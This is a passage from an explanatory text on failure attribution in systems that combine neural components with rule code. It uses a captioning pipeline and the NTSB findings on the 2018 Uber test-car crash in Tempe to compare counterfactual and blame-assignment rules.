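Another photo shows a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and workers corrected the list. The new caption was worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and described a person instead.

Similarly, when workers corrected only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions went from 57.8% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be chance. But the captions suggest a real problem, since the language model sometimes couldn't use the corrected words sensibly and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector should come with a better language model.

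Code can cause the same effect when it compensates for a network's consistent errors. For instance, the robot program that shrank every box by a tenth did slightly worse when the boxes were already the right size. Chance can also cause it. One of Sharma's payment agents shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and on average it lost slightly less money with faulty messages than with perfect ones, because sometimes the message that would have prompted a bad shipment never arrived.

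A correction that makes the result worse has a negative gain. If such losses outweigh the part's gains in other orders, its Shapley value is negative too. Even so, the original output can still be wrong. The photo contained no computer, and a designer who kept that mistake because it improved the caption would have trouble as soon as someone improved the language model.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)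 includes this record of how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
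| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The NTSB's description of the classifier doesn't specify what kind of model it was, so comparing it to the network in a hybrid agent is an interpretation. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the rules that turned classifications into predictions:

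- When an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its tracking history, the record of where it had been.
- The system generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.
- It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary.
- It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a path from the person's speed if the classification stayed "pedestrian".

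Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time. Each time the classification changed, the system lost the evidence of her sideways movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification briefly held, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, like traffic. The system therefore didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

When the system finally placed Herzberg fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, two braking rules applied. The first delayed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. Under the second rule, if the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert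 and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

### What would have changed the outcome

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses this crash to show why a wrong prediction doesn't identify the faulty part. The predictor may have made the error itself, it may have received a wrong classification, or the planner may have been unable to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. The paper suggests asking what would have happened if one part had worked correctly. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) likewise points out that the rival claims about blame for the crash all involve counterfactual questions.

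The NTSB's evidence answers some of these questions much better than others:

| Change | Would it have prevented the crash? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classify Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout | Possibly | The rules allowed a path prediction in this case, but the NTSB describes no test of this change alone. |
| Keep one wrong classification throughout | Unclear | When "vehicle" or "bicycle" held briefly, the predicted path was still wrong. |
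| Keep the tracking history when the classification changes | Possibly | Uber later made this change, but simulated it only together with others. |
| Remove the one-second delay | Probably not | The other braking rule would still have ruled out hard braking. |
| Use Uber's September 2018 software | Yes, in simulation | Uber reported that the car would have braked more than 4 seconds before impact. |
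| Leave Volvo's own emergency braking on | Probably | The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated variations, assuming ideal sensors. |
| Have an attentive operator | Probably | The NTSB estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. |

The simulation of Uber's new software is the strongest evidence that changes to the driving system could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the rules. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, but it also kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and had no braking delay. In the two-by-two table, the simulation fills the cell where both the classifier and the rules are repaired, and the crash fills the cell where neither is. There are no results for repairing only the classifier or only the rules.

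Based on the rules, fixing either the classification or the handling of tracking history might have been enough. A steady classification of "pedestrian" would have preserved the history, and code that kept the history would have made the changing classifications less harmful. Confirming this would require running the old software on the recorded sensor data twice, with a different one of the two changes each time.

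The braking rules interacted in the opposite way. The other rule would still have prevented hard braking without the delay, and the delay alone would have left only the last 0.2 seconds for it. Removing both might not have helped much either, since the most important errors had happened before the rules took effect. The system also limited how quickly braking could increase, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph.

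### Rules for naming one culprit

Accident investigators, managers and courts often have to name a main cause anyway. The NTSB, which doesn't assign blame, found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that the operator was the only party indicted.

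Engineers tend to use simpler rules. Applied only to the driving system, four common ones give different answers:

| Rule | Culprit in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Earliest error | The classification as a vehicle, 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Largest effect | Unknown, because nobody reported separate tests |
| Cheapest repair | Probably the rule that discarded the tracking history |
| Violated specification | The classifier, because the rules worked as designed |

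The earliest error is easy to find in a log, but it may have had little effect. Sharma blamed the earliest message that was late or missing, and this identified the planted cause in only 7% of episodes with one harmful fault. In CanTest, Chen and colleagues improve on this method by considering only errors whose correction makes the run succeed. Which error came first also depends on whether the human operator is included. The operator began looking down 6 seconds before impact, slightly before the system's first wrong classification.

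Choosing the largest effect makes sense when an engineer can test each repair separately and the effects differ clearly. In Tempe, the three changes with the best evidence were the new software, Volvo's braking and an attentive operator. Each would probably have been enough, so their effects are too similar to single one out.

For an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash, the most useful rule is to attribute the failure to the part that is easiest to repair. Keeping an object's history when its classification changes looks much easier than building a classifier that never changes its classification of an object. But the NTSB's reports don't give the costs or show whether this change would work by itself. Turning Volvo's braking back on required Uber to change the frequency of its own radars and work with Volvo to decide which system had priority over the brakes.

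Checking whether a component violated its specification can help settle a dispute between a company and its supplier, but it can't show that the specification was bad. The Tempe system discarded the history and withheld hard braking as its designers intended, but the NTSB concluded that the braking design had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB also considered classification errors predictable in an experimental system, so the rest of the design should have allowed for them.

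*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid attributions, and that an analysis should list them with a reason for each. For the Tempe driving system, the list would include the changing classifications, the rule that discarded the tracking history, and the lack of allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. An engineer with the old software and the recorded sensor data could test all eight combinations of repairs for these three causes.
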